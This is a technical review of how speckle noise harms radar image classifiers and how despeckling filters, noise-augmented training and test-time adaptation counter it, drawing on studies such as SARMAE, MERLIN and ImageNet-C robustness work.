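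For magnetisation perpendicular to the film, the score was about 0.84 without noise. It stayed above roughly 0.73 even at a speckle variance of 1, the variance of single-look intensity speckle, if the network had trained on equally noisy data. For magnetisation along the film, the score fell at much lower noise levels. Each map combines 100 frames, which averages out much of the noise, so a classifier given one noisy image would probably do worse.

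Networks trained on clean data failed at much lower noise levels, and their scores could be misleading. Under very strong noise, they often marked nearly the whole film as defective. If defects cover 5% of a picture, a network that marks everything gets a Dice score of about 0.10 and one that marks nothing gets zero, although neither has located the defects.

Singh and Krishna found that adding speckle made land-cover classification much worse. They trained a simple classifier on top of SARMAE, the radar model whose speckle-selective neurons they had studied, to assign 19 labels to images from the Sentinel-1 satellite. They kept SARMAE's weights fixed. They scored the classifier by average precision, which is high when images that have a label rank above those that don't, and averaged this over the labels. On 1,600 test images, the score fell from 47.75% for the images as supplied to 28.22%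 when they multiplied the images by single-look speckle.

The speckle removed about 41% of the score. But the classifier had never trained on speckle this strong, and a version that had trained on it lost much less. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar input, not from a loss of the information needed to recognise the land cover.

### Where speckle does its damage inside SARMAE

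Singh and Krishna published these results in a November 2026 study of which neurons in SARMAE have to change for the network to recover from speckle. Each of SARMAE's 12 encoder blocks combines self-attention with an MLP, a layer of 3,072 neurons. The neurons that respond most selectively to speckle were the obvious candidates for repair.

The main tests used artificial scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, whose true reflectivity is known. SARMAE received 49 of the 196 tiles in each scene and had to fill in the rest. The score was the correlation $r$ between the filled-in pixels and the clean scene. To restore a neuron, the team ran the network on the clean image, recorded the neuron's values, and then inserted them while the network processed the speckled image. The share of the damage this repaired is

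$$R = \frac{r_{\text{restored}} - r_{\text{speckled}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{speckled}}}$$

with each correlation averaged over the scenes. In one set of 72 scenes, speckle lowered the correlation from 0.951 to 0.678 and restoration raised it to 0.801, so $R$ was 45%.

Restoring the 36 neurons that remained speckle-selective with tiles hidden gave −2.5%, a slight deterioration. Restoring the whole first MLP recovered roughly 80%. To find the neurons responsible, the team multiplied the difference between each neuron's clean and speckled values by the gradient of the score with respect to that neuron:

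$$s_i = \sum_t \left(a_{it}^{\text{clean}} - a_{it}^{\text{speckled}}\right) \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{it}}$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the value of neuron $i$ at token $t$. The score $s_i$ is large if moving the neuron towards its clean value would improve the reconstruction. The 64 neurons with the highest scores, about 2% of the layer, recovered 44.1% on scenes not used to choose them.

A large intervention might help just because it is large, so the team ran several controls. In the next table, the −2.5% comes from the scenes the team used to choose the 64 neurons. The other results come from two sets of new scenes, where those neurons recovered 44.1% and 44.7%.

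| Neurons restored | Source of the values | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective | Same scene, clean | −2.5% |
| 64 with the highest $s_i$ | Same scene, clean | 44.1% |
| 64 that speckle changes most | Same scene, clean | 29.1% |
| 64 at random (three sets) | Same scene, clean | 0.2 to 5.1% |
| 64 with the highest $s_i$ | Another clean scene, change of equal size | −20.2% |

Clean values from the wrong scene made the reconstruction worse, so the 64 neurons must carry information about what is in the picture, not just whether it is clean. They also mattered in images without speckle, where replacing their values with averages lowered the correlation by 0.042, compared with less than 0.002 for the six control sets.

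Restoring the 64 could still have worked by correcting the 36 selective neurons later in the network. To test this, the team restored the 64 while holding the 36 at their speckled values. This kept 96.5% of the gain, so the selective neurons hardly had to change. The test doesn't show that the network could do without them, because they were still contributing their speckled values.

The 64 neurons are specific to this network. In a similar transformer trained on photographs, restoration worked best in the third MLP, and the best small sets recovered only 12 to 18%.

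### From filling in pictures to naming land cover

For land-cover classification, restoring the same 64 neurons changed the score by −0.19 points, with a 95% interval from −1.37 to 0.88. Restoring a new set of 64 neurons, chosen for their effect on classification, didn't help either. Restoring the whole first MLP raised the score by 4.28 points, about a fifth of the drop caused by speckle.

In the reverse experiment, inserting the first MLP's speckled values into a run on an image without added speckle reproduced the entire loss, so damage in the first MLP is enough to spoil the classification. Repairing that damage doesn't restore the classification, probably because a transformer adds each MLP's output to its input, which lets speckle reach later layers without passing through the MLP.

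It isn't clear why the 64 neurons help with one task and not the other. In the classification test, the network received every tile instead of a quarter of them, the images were real scenes, and the features were averaged over the whole image. These three things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

### Why a box filter beat the learned correction

Restoration requires a clean image, which nobody has in practice. Singh and Krishna therefore trained a linear model on 216 artificial scenes to predict the clean values of the 64 neurons from the speckled ones. The model repaired 20.6% of the damage to reconstruction. A box filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 7 by 7 square around it, repaired 47.6% without training.

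Part of the reason is that the learned correction would have done slightly worse than the filter even if it had predicted the clean values of the 64 neurons perfectly. Inserting the exact values repaired 43.8% on the same scenes. The filter cleans the image before it enters the network, which helps every neuron and also the signal that bypasses the first MLP.

Predicting the whole first MLP raised the recovery to 44.4%, about the same as the filter. But on clean input it lowered the correlation by 0.092, compared with 0.009 for the filter. The linear model had trained only on speckled input, so it probably corrected noise that wasn't there.

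The artificial scenes also suit averaging because they consist of broad shapes with fairly uniform interiors, where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same true intensity. A harbour full of small boats would be a harder test for a filter that averages 49 pixels.

### Measuring harm without a clean image

With real radar images, researchers have to make their own clean reference. Singh and Krishna smoothed images from Sentinel-1 and Capella's commercial satellites, and treated the results as clean. For Sentinel-1, they added single-look speckle to the smoothed images. For Capella, they made the speckled input by filtering the original single-look signal, which already contained speckle. Restoring the 64 neurons repaired 28.0% of the damage on Sentinel-1 and 35.0% on Capella, which suggests the result isn't limited to artificial scenes. However, smoothing removes real detail along with speckle,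 and a score based on such a reference favours any method that also smooths.

They also made a reference by averaging Sentinel-1 images from other dates, which keeps more detail if nothing on the ground changes. Across 57 image sections from five sites, SARMAE's reconstruction correlated at 0.598 with this reference when the model was given the reference itself, and at 0.578 when it was given the ordinary image. The 0.02 difference was below the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance, so they didn't test restoration on unaltered images. Sentinel-1's standard images already average several looks, which may leave little damage to find, or the reference may have been too imperfect to reveal it.

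Classification partly avoids the need for a clean image, because a ship's label can come from shipping records. Accuracy on real images is then a fair measure of how well the network performs with everything in them at once. It doesn't show how much speckle lowers accuracy, since there is no speckle-free version to compare. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces both the speckle and the resolution, so a change in accuracy could come from either.

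Averaging repeated ultrasound frames from a fixed position removes electronic noise but not speckle, which stays the same from frame to frame. To get independent speckle, the operator has to change the angle or frequency, but this also changes how the tissue appears. Optical coherence tomography, which builds pictures of tissue such as the retina from reflected light, has the same problem.

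## Does it help to filter out speckle before classification?

Despeckling means estimating the underlying intensity of a scene from a speckled image. The 7 by 7 box filter that repaired nearly half the damage to SARMAE's reconstructions is the crudest way to do it. It averages the same way across the edge of a field as inside it, so it blurs every outline. Better filters average more strongly where the scene looks uniform.

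### The Lee and Frost filters

The Lee filter, published in 1980, sets the amount of averaging from the statistics of a small window around each pixel. If $I$ is the pixel's intensity and $\bar{I}$ is the mean of the window, the estimate of the true intensity is

$$\hat{R} = \bar{I} + W\,(I - \bar{I}), \qquad W = 1 - \frac{C_S^2}{C_I^2}$$

Here $C_I^2$ is the variance in the window divided by the squared mean, and $C_S^2$ is the value that speckle alone would produce, which is $1/L$ for an image with $L$ looks.

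At four looks, $C_S^2$ is 0.25. In a flat area, speckle causes all the variation, so $C_I^2$ is also about 0.25, $W$ is 0 and the output is the mean. At an edge where $C_I^2$ is 1, $W$ is 0.75, and the filter keeps three quarters of each pixel's difference from the mean. A pixel of 180 in a window with a mean of 100 becomes 100 in the flat area and 160 at the edge. Travert, Goeury and colleagues (2025) also divide the weight by $1 + 1/L$ in *Evaluating the effects of preprocessing, method selection, and hyperparameter tuning*, a study of flood maps from radar images. This division gives the exact result for multiplicative noise and lowers the weight at the edge to 0.6.

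The user has to give the filter the right number of looks. If they enter one look by mistake, $C_S^2$ becomes 1, the weight at the same edge falls to 0, and the filter blurs the edge like a box filter.

Suppose a boat of 3 by 3 pixels is ten times as bright as the sea around it. A 7 by 7 box filter reduces it to 2.7 times the brightness of the sea and smears it over 9 by 9 pixels. At four looks, the Lee filter has a weight of about 0.9 in any window that contains the whole boat, so the boat stays about nine times as bright as the open sea. But the sea pixels next to the boat get the same weight and keep most of their speckle, so the filter removes the least speckle around the objects that a classifier most needs to recognise.

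The Frost filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Before rescaling, the weight of a neighbour at distance $d$ is

$$w = e^{-A\, C_I^2\, d}$$

where $A$ is a damping factor that the user chooses. With $A = 2$, a neighbour three pixels away gets 22% of the central pixel's weight in the flat four-look area, but only 0.25% at the edge.

Non-local filters average pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if the pixels are far apart. A pixel on the edge of a roof, for example, can be averaged with pixels on similar roof edges elsewhere in the image. Radar versions use the known distribution of speckle to measure similarity. SAR-BM3D, one of the best known, groups similar blocks and filters them together. Lattari and colleagues say it gives good results but is among the slowest methods.

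### Networks that learn to remove speckle

A despeckling network learns from examples what radar scenes look like without speckle. *SAR image despeckling through convolutional neural networks* (2017) describes a 17-layer CNN that works on the logarithm of the image, where speckle is additive. The network estimates the speckle instead of the scene, which makes training faster. The software subtracts this estimate, corrects for the non-zero mean of the logarithm of speckle, and converts the result back from the logarithmic scale.

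Other networks work on the original intensities. The one in *SAR Image Despeckling Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) estimates the speckle factor at each pixel and divides the image by it. Skipping the logarithm avoids the bias and long dark tail it introduces, but the network then has to handle noise that is stronger in bright areas.

Both kinds usually train on pairs of speckled and clean images. Clean radar images don't exist, so researchers use photographs with simulated speckle or averages of radar images from many dates. Mullissa, Marcos and colleagues (2020) point out in *deSpeckNet* that most networks learn to remove speckle that follows one particular distribution, which limits their use on real images whose noise statistics are unknown.

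A despeckling network can be trained without clean images. Bordone Molini, Valsesia and colleagues (2020), in *Speckle2Void*, train a network to predict each pixel from its neighbours, with the pixel itself hidden. If speckle is independent from pixel to pixel, the neighbours contain no information about the hidden pixel's speckle, so the network can only learn to predict the underlying scene. Real speckle is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so the method needs extra processing first to reduce that correlation. It also struggles with isolated bright points, which can't be predicted from the pixels around them.

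### MERLIN

*As if by magic* (Dalsasso, Denis and Tupin, 2021) avoids both problems. Before a radar processor computes intensities, it has the complex sum of echoes $u + iv$ for each pixel. In the standard speckle model, the real part $u$ and the imaginary part $v$ are independent noisy measurements of the same true intensity $R$, taken at the same moment.

The training method, called MERLIN, gives the network only the real part and scores its estimate $r$ against the imaginary part. Over all pixels $k$, the loss is

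$$\sum_k \left( \frac{1}{2} \log r_k + \frac{v_k^2}{r_k} \right)$$

The average of $v^2$ is $R/2$, so the expected loss at a pixel is $\frac{1}{2}\log r + R/(2r)$, which is smallest when $r = R$. The network can't lower its loss by reproducing the speckle in $v$, because nothing in $u$ predicts it. Training also swaps the roles of $u$ and $v$. After training, the network processes each part separately, and the software averages the two estimates.

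The method still works when the speckle is grainy, because neighbouring values of $u$ can be similar as long as they are independent of $v$. However, the network receives only half of the data at a time, and each part alone is as noisy as an image with half a look.

Dalsasso and colleagues compared despeckling methods on seven scenes with simulated single-look speckle. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 dB when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. The speckled images averaged 12.0 dB, compared with 23.2 dB after filtering with SAR-BM3D, 22.1 dB with Speckle2Void and 25.1 dB with MERLIN. MERLIN's network reached 25.6 dB when it received the full intensity and was trained on pairs of speckled images simulated from the same clean scene. MERLIN itself needs no clean scenes, and its mean squared error was only about 10% larger.

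MERLIN needs the complex data. When Dalsasso and colleagues gave it actual intensity images with made-up random phases, speckle and a fine false texture remained. Most Sentinel-1 images also need extra processing to make the real and imaginary parts independent. In multi-channel radar, the relationship between channels breaks this independence, and *Just Project! Multi-Channel Despeckling, the Easy Way* (2024) restores it by first combining the channels into single images. *PolMERLIN* (2024) instead uses what images in different polarisations have in common, and reports better results than MERLIN.

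Learned despeckling also takes longer. On an image of about six million pixels, Travert and colleagues needed a few seconds for the Lee filter and around four minutes for SAR2SAR, a network that trains on pairs of radar images from different dates. The computational load matters more on board a satellite, and *Hardware-Aware Deployment of Joint SAR Compression and Despeckling on FPGA* (2026) describes it as significant there.

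### A cleaner image can be harder to classify

Filtering can improve one measure of image quality while worsening another. Al-Senaikh and Rubel (2026), in *Development of a hybrid method VGG16-FrostNet for adaptive despeckling*, applied the Frost filter to simulated images with three to six looks and picked the damping factor that gave each image the highest PSNR. The average PSNR rose from 24.7 to 30.8 dB, but a score for how well the detected edges match those of the clean image fell from 0.71 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match.

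Filtering can also make recognition worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Noise Removal-based SAR Image Recognition using DnCNN and Wavelet Transform*, added speckle to MSTAR images of eight kinds of target. In the first stage of their filter, a 29-layer CNN estimates the speckle in the logarithm of the image and subtracts it. The second stage uses a wavelet transform to split the result into components at several scales, then shrinks them and sets the smallest to zero. They also tried the wavelet stage alone and the two stages in reverse order, each time with a CNN and a vision transformer as classifiers.

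| Images | PSNR | CNN accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 99.5% | 91% |
| Speckle added | 11.6 dB | 94% | 58% |
| Wavelets only | 14.1 dB | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| Wavelets, then network | 15.5 dB | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| Network, then wavelets | 16.9 dB | 96% | 92.4% |

Every filter raised the PSNR, but two of the three made the CNN less accurate than it was with no filter. The transformer was much more accurate on the same filtered images. So a user can't rely on the PSNR, or on a test with another classifier, to predict whether a filter will help.

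The full filter recovered 2 of the 5.5 percentage points that the CNN had lost. The gain looks larger on the F1 score, which also penalises false labels for each class. That score was 0.991 on the original images, 0.868 with speckle and 0.953 after filtering. (The paper's conclusion gives quite different image-quality figures from its table, so those are less certain than the accuracies.)

The test was easy for the filter in two ways. The added noise was fairly mild, at 10 dB below the signal, or about ten looks if the figure compares their power in the usual way. The original MSTAR images also served as the clean reference, although they contain natural speckle, so the filter only had to restore those images, not recover the true intensities. Choi and colleagues don't compare filtering with training a classifier on the noisy images, the obvious alternative.

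### Lost detail or unfamiliar images?

The objection to filtering first is that a filter has only the speckled image to work with, so it can't add information about that particular scene, but it can remove some, as the box filter did to the boat. A large enough classifier could also do the filtering in its own first layers and so match any result obtained on filtered images. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters are enough to average a 7 by 7 square.

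By this argument, filtering first can help only when the classifier hasn't learned to handle speckle itself. This is common because labelled radar images of ships and vehicles are scarce. MERLIN can train a despeckling network on entire archives of unlabelled images, so that network may have learned more about radar scenes than the classifier has.

A filter that removes nothing important can still do harm if the classifier has never seen filtered images. Singh and Krishna's results help separate this effect from the loss of detail. They applied a Lee filter to the Sentinel-1 images in their land-cover test, first with the original classifier and then with classifiers they had trained on images both with and without added speckle. This training also slightly adjusted SARMAE itself. The scores are again average precision.

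| Classifier | Filter | Images as supplied | Single-look speckle added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 47.8% | 28.2% |
| Original | Lee | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Retrained | None | 48.6% | 44.7% |
| Retrained | Applied in training and testing | 46.4% | 45.2% |

With the original classifier, the Lee filter recovered almost half of the points lost to added speckle, but it lowered the score on the images as supplied by 12.4 points. After retraining, filtering lowered the score on those images by only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.9. So most of the 12.4-point drop occurred because the filtered images were unfamiliar to the classifier, and perhaps 2 points of it came from lost detail. With speckle added, the retrained classifiers' scores differed by half a point, which is well within the uncertainty.

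The box filter's scores with the original classifier were almost the same as the Lee filter's, at 35.2% and 37.1%. The likely reason is the Lee filter's setting for the number of looks. The images as supplied already average several looks, so a Lee filter set for single-look speckle would smooth nearly everything in them. A filter matched to those images might have lowered the scores less.

Travert and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in flood mapping, where a classifier labels each pixel as flooded or dry. Their CNN had been trained on unfiltered Sentinel-1 images, and they kept its weights fixed. For one image of the river Garonne in France, varying the window of a median filter between 3, 5 and 7 pixels changed the flooded area on the CNN's map by 38 km². The study area covers 136 km², and the flood covered 83 km² in a simulation. The same change of filter altered the result by less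 than 1 km² for methods that only compare brightness with a threshold. This fits the idea that filtering disrupts a CNN's classification by changing the texture it was trained on, though the flooded area alone isn't enough to tell which map was the most accurate.

Some designs still use the unfiltered image. Travert and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on each pixel's original intensity together with its averages over three window sizes. It did worse than the CNN, but the CNN had other advantages, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether keeping the original intensity helps. *SAFE* (2024), a network that extracts features from radar images, uses MERLIN only to prepare some of its training images, so it needs no filter after training.

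### Training the filter and the classifier together

The best reply to the objection is that nobody has to design the filter separately. If a despeckling network $g$ feeds its output straight into a classifier $f$, the gradient of the classification error can pass back through both. With simulated speckle, where the clean image $x$ is known, a typical objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x')),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \|g(x') - x\|^2\right]$$

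The first term is smaller when the label is right and the second when the picture is clean, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. If the filter removes a detail that the classifier needs, the first term grows and training corrects the filter. The classifier also trains on the filter's output from the start, so filtering doesn't produce a kind of image that is new to it.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) describes a system that couples a despeckling network to a classifier. The system identified ten kinds of ground target with over 82% accuracy at various levels of speckle, but without the accuracy of the classifier alone, we can't tell how much the coupling contributed. The ship classifier that Lin and colleagues designed to suppress speckle did hardly better than an ordinary transformer on OpenSARShip.

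Al-Senaikh and Rubel built the classical Frost filter into a network as a layer. The network predicts the filter's damping factor for each pixel, between 0.5 and 10. They had to replace $C_I^2$ in the weights with $C_I$, because the square can make the weights near edges so small that the gradient vanishes. On their simulated images, this network reached a PSNR of 34.2 dB and an edge score of 0.83, so it avoided the damage to edges that the ordinary Frost filter had done. They trained it to reproduce clean images and didn't test recognition.

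A despeckling stage adds layers and computation, which could raise accuracy by themselves. To show that the filtering helps, a study would have to compare the combined despeckler and classifier with an ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on the same speckled images.

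## Can training make a classifier tolerate speckle?

An alternative to despeckling is to train the classifier on speckled images. In Singh and Krishna's land-cover test, this raised the score on images with added single-look speckle from 28.2% to 44.7% without any filter. The usual method is noise augmentation, which adds simulated noise to training images and keeps their labels.

### How noise augmentation works

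At each training step, the computer takes a batch of labelled images and sets half of them aside unchanged. For every other image it draws an array of random factors $s$, multiplies the image by it and clips the result to the valid range. The labels stay the same, and the network trains on both halves together. An image gets new factors each time it comes up, so the network can't memorise the noise. For the noisy half, the aim is

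$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_s\, \big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\operatorname{clip}(x * s)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Adversarial training on patches replaces the average over $s$ in this formula with a maximum. Finding that maximum requires a search, whereas drawing random factors takes almost no computation.

A linear model with weights $w$ shows what such training encourages. If we use the squared error and ignore clipping, the average over the noise is

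$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(w \cdot (x * s) - y)^2\big] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

The last term penalises large weights on bright pixels. Suppose the model has to estimate the brightness of a uniform area of 36 pixels. It could use one pixel with a weight of 1, or all 36 with a weight of 1/36 each. Using all 36 makes the penalty 36 times smaller, so training pushes the model to average over many pixels.

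Weak noise in training changes little, and very strong noise hides the object, so the network has to learn labels for pictures that no longer show it.

### Training on noisy photographs

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of this method in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further with noise, and tested it on the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. Training with speckle noise raised its average accuracy on these corruptions from 39.2% to 46.4%.

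Most of that gain came from corruptions that resemble the training noise. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 54% on the benchmark's three noise types, but by only about two percentage points on the other 12 corruption types. The 15 types include shot noise, which grows with brightness as speckle does, but not speckle itself.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
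| Speckle noise | 46.4% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus artistic styles | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered copies) | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Gaussian noise worked best at a single, fairly high strength. Mixing several weaker strengths gave almost the same overall accuracy but helped less with blur, weather and other corruptions that don't involve noise. Earlier studies had found little benefit from training on noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of them used much stronger noise, while another trained its network from scratch and added noise to every image.

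The best noise strength also depends on the task. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found that making 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images noisy improved robustness substantially, and that $\sigma = 0.1$ or 0.3 gave the best balance. Accuracy on noisy images was lower with $\sigma = 0.5$, but those networks were also tested on the noisiest images, so the training noise may not be the only cause.

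A small second network generates the learned noise from random numbers and is trained to make the classifier fail. It controls the distribution of the noise but can't tailor the noise to a particular image, so its attacks are much weaker than a deliberately designed patch. The classifier and the noise network train in turns. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the current noise, and 20% gets noise from earlier rounds so that the classifier continues to tolerate that noise.

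To measure the effect, the team increased the noise on each image until the label changed. For the original network, the median noise size needed was 39.0 for Gaussian noise but only 15.7 for learned noise. After training on learned noise, these rose to 136.7 and 95.4. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, at 76.0% compared with 76.1%.

### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

Rusak and colleagues also tested networks that other teams had trained against faint adversarial changes to the whole image. This training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and ResNet-152's from 45.0% to 35.0%. Fog and low contrast caused about half of ResNet-152's loss. Its accuracy in fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%, probably because fog leaves only faint differences in brightness, which the network has learned to ignore. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise hardly changed. The adversarially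 trained ResNet-50 was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, so part of the drop isn't specific to corruption.

Conversely, noise training helped a little against adversarial attacks. Under an attack that could change each value by at most 0.001, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% after Gaussian noise training and 58.5% after adversarial training. But 0.001 is only about a quarter of one grey level. Under the stronger attack in *PRBench*, a noise-trained network's accuracy was just 0.05%.

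### Newer networks

Better augmentation and larger networks have since improved on these results. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through altered image-processing networks, gives 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and 65.2% with the larger ResNeXt-101. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix still helped in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), lowering the average error on corrupted images from 62.4% to 60.8%.

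Training on huge collections of pictures also helps. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and reports that it had the best ImageNet-C result among the networks compared. Each network's weights stayed fixed while a simple classifier learned from its features. Speckle is still harder than some other corruptions. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a simple classifier on top of a transformer with 307 million parameters scored 74.5% with speckle noise, 79.5% with motion blur and 90.2% with altered contrast.

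### Adding speckle to radar images

A photograph starts without speckle, but a radar image doesn't. If an image with $L$ looks gets extra speckle equivalent to $K$ looks, the variance of the combined factor is

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{LK}$$

Adding single-look speckle to a single-look image therefore gives a variance of 3, three times what the standard model predicts for any real image. *GeoSET* (2026), which describes a system that turns radar images into optical-looking ones, uses added speckle in training but notes that this doesn't simulate an image with fewer looks. Choosing $K$ to match the variance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the product of two gamma factors doesn't follow a gamma distribution.

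*Speckle-Noise-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network for SAR Target Recognition* (2019) reduces this problem by despeckling the training images with an improved Lee filter and then adding fresh speckle. It also penalises the network if speckle changes its internal features. One way to write such an objective is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x * s_1),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \|h(x * s_1) - h(x * s_2)\|^2$$

where $x$ is the despeckled image, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two draws of speckle and $h$ gives the features. The second term alone would be smallest if the features never changed at all, even between a tank and a truck. The first term prevents this, because the network still has to tell the classes apart. The paper reports notably better accuracy on MSTAR than conventional methods. A weakness of the approach is that any detail the filter removes is missing from every training image made this way.

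Adding speckle doesn't always make much difference. *SPACE-SET* (2026), which describes another system for converting radar images to optical ones, found only slight improvements in picture quality. It suggests that training images from more satellites, with more varied speckle, might increase the benefit.

### Pretraining on unlabelled radar images

Labelled radar images are scarce, so many networks first learn from unlabelled ones by predicting hidden parts of each image. *SARMAE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds extra speckle to the images before this task. It replaces each pixel with a random value from a gamma distribution whose mean is the original pixel value, then hides 75% of the tiles. The network is trained to predict the hidden tiles as they were before the extra speckle was added.

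In their comparison, this noise raised accuracy on ships from 82.2% to 86.8%. It hardly changed ship detection (64.2% to 64.4%) and slightly improved land-cover mapping (64.4% to 65.2%). Real speckle may not fully explain these gains, because the training also included Gaussian and uniform noise. Pretraining didn't make the network immune to speckle. Singh and Krishna's classifier used the same network and still needed training on speckled images.

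SARMAE's targets are radar images that also contain speckle. Even if the network predicts the true intensity $R$ of a hidden pixel perfectly, the squared error is still $R^2/L$ on average, because the target's random speckle can't be predicted from the visible tiles. The errors from speckle average out over many images, but they make each training step noisier.

*Predicting Gradient is Better* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents SAR-JEPA, a method that trains a network to predict edge strength instead of pixels. To calculate the edge strength at a pixel, the method takes the average intensities $M_1$ and $M_2$ on opposite sides of it and computes $\log(M_1/M_2)$, both horizontally and vertically, then combines the two results. An edge between areas of intensity 200 and 100 therefore counts the same as one between 20 and 10. Subtracting the averages instead would make speckle produce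 much larger false edges in bright areas than in dark ones.

They changed only the prediction target and then trained on ten labelled images per class:

| Prediction target | Vehicles (MSTAR) | Sea targets (FUSAR-Ship) | Aircraft (SAR-ACD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 55.3% | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Smoothed pixels | 57.7% | 78.4% | 51.9% |
| Edge directions from differences | 30.2% | 58.1% | 51.7% |
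| Edge directions from ratios | 64.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge strength from ratios | 70.3% | 81.3% | 54.8% |

Switching from differences to ratios more than doubled accuracy on vehicles but did not change it on aircraft. The vehicle result supports the idea that the target should suit multiplicative noise. The advantage over pixels shrinks with more labels, to 7.1 points on vehicles and one point on sea targets with 40 images per class.

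A successor that combines edge strengths at several scales does better still. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report 93.4% on MSTAR with one labelled image per class, compared with 71.7% for the same network pretrained on pixels. They also found that simulated speckle changed their pretraining target about 100 times less than it changed the pixels. That figure probably exaggerates the advantage, because it compares absolute differences, which shrink when the method compresses its target into a narrow range. The simulated speckle was also mild, equivalent to 16 looks or more.

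### When the label depends on the speckle

Noise augmentation trains a network to treat speckle as irrelevant to the label. This is appropriate for recognizing ships, but a laser-cutting system can use speckle to identify the material. Salem and Diab tested which changes to the training images a material classifier of this kind can tolerate. They compared 20 combinations of changes on two CNNs, with three training runs each.

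Blur was the most damaging. Independent noise at each pixel was also harmful, keeping the F1 score of EfficientNet-B0, a CNN, at about 0.23 or below. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels did not cause such damage. Salem and Diab conclude that training noise should preserve the spatial structure of speckle.

They also report that smoothly varying noise improves the classifier, but the evidence is weaker. EfficientNet-B0 did about as well with plain random crops as with this noise. The reported benefit comes from a regression that assumes the score falls linearly with blur, but even the mildest blur made the score collapse. A straight line fitted to that collapse underestimates what the score would be without any changes, so a harmless change can look helpful.

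### Adjusting the network to the images it receives

A CNN can also adapt after training, without labels. Many CNNs use batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that later layers receive values in the range they were trained on. After training, the network normally uses the means and variances from its training images. Noise changes these statistics, so the stored values no longer match those of the noisy images.

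Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, update them from the new images. With $n$ new images, the variance becomes

$$\bar{\sigma}^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$$

where $N$ sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The mean changes in the same way. Suppose noise raises a feature's variance from 1 to 4. With $N = 16$ and eight new images, the network uses a variance of 2. The feature's values are then 1.4 times as spread out as later layers expect, instead of twice.

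On ImageNet-C, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% using eight images, and to 50.7% using all 50,000. It also adds to the benefit of noise training, raising the accuracy of a network trained on learned noise from 50.4% to 58.0%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found the largest gains under noise. On CIFAR-10-C, updating the statistics from batches of 200 images raised accuracy by 26 percentage points under noise and by 12 on average. But it lowered accuracy in a few of the 75 test conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness or fog that the network already handled well.

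The new images need similar noise and a normal mixture of contents. If a batch contains only ships, the statistics reflect the ships as well as the speckle. Schneider and colleagues also found almost no benefit, or a slight loss, for large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion pictures. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which recalculates its statistics for every image, so they have no stored values to replace. Methods that adjust other parameters can still apply, and *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests some of them on such networks, including on single images and mixed corruptions.

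### What 1,000 correct answers guarantee

Because speckle is random, we can measure how often it makes a classifier fail on a given image. Suppose the network labels the image correctly under 1,000 independent draws of simulated speckle. A network with error rate $\epsilon$ would do this with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $\epsilon = 0.003$, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. With one error in 1,000 draws, the limit rises to about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 draws without an error.

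The general formula for any number of errors is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses to certify image-matching software. If $K$ of $n$ answers are correct and $K$ is above zero, the lower limit on the success rate is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $n - K + 1$ has 5% of its probability. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control software, explains that the bound is valid for any number of trials if they are independent and come from the same distribution.

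A thousand speckle draws on one image measure the classifier's error rate on that image only. To bound the average error rate across images, a tester should draw a new image and new speckle each time. The result then applies to further images from the same source.

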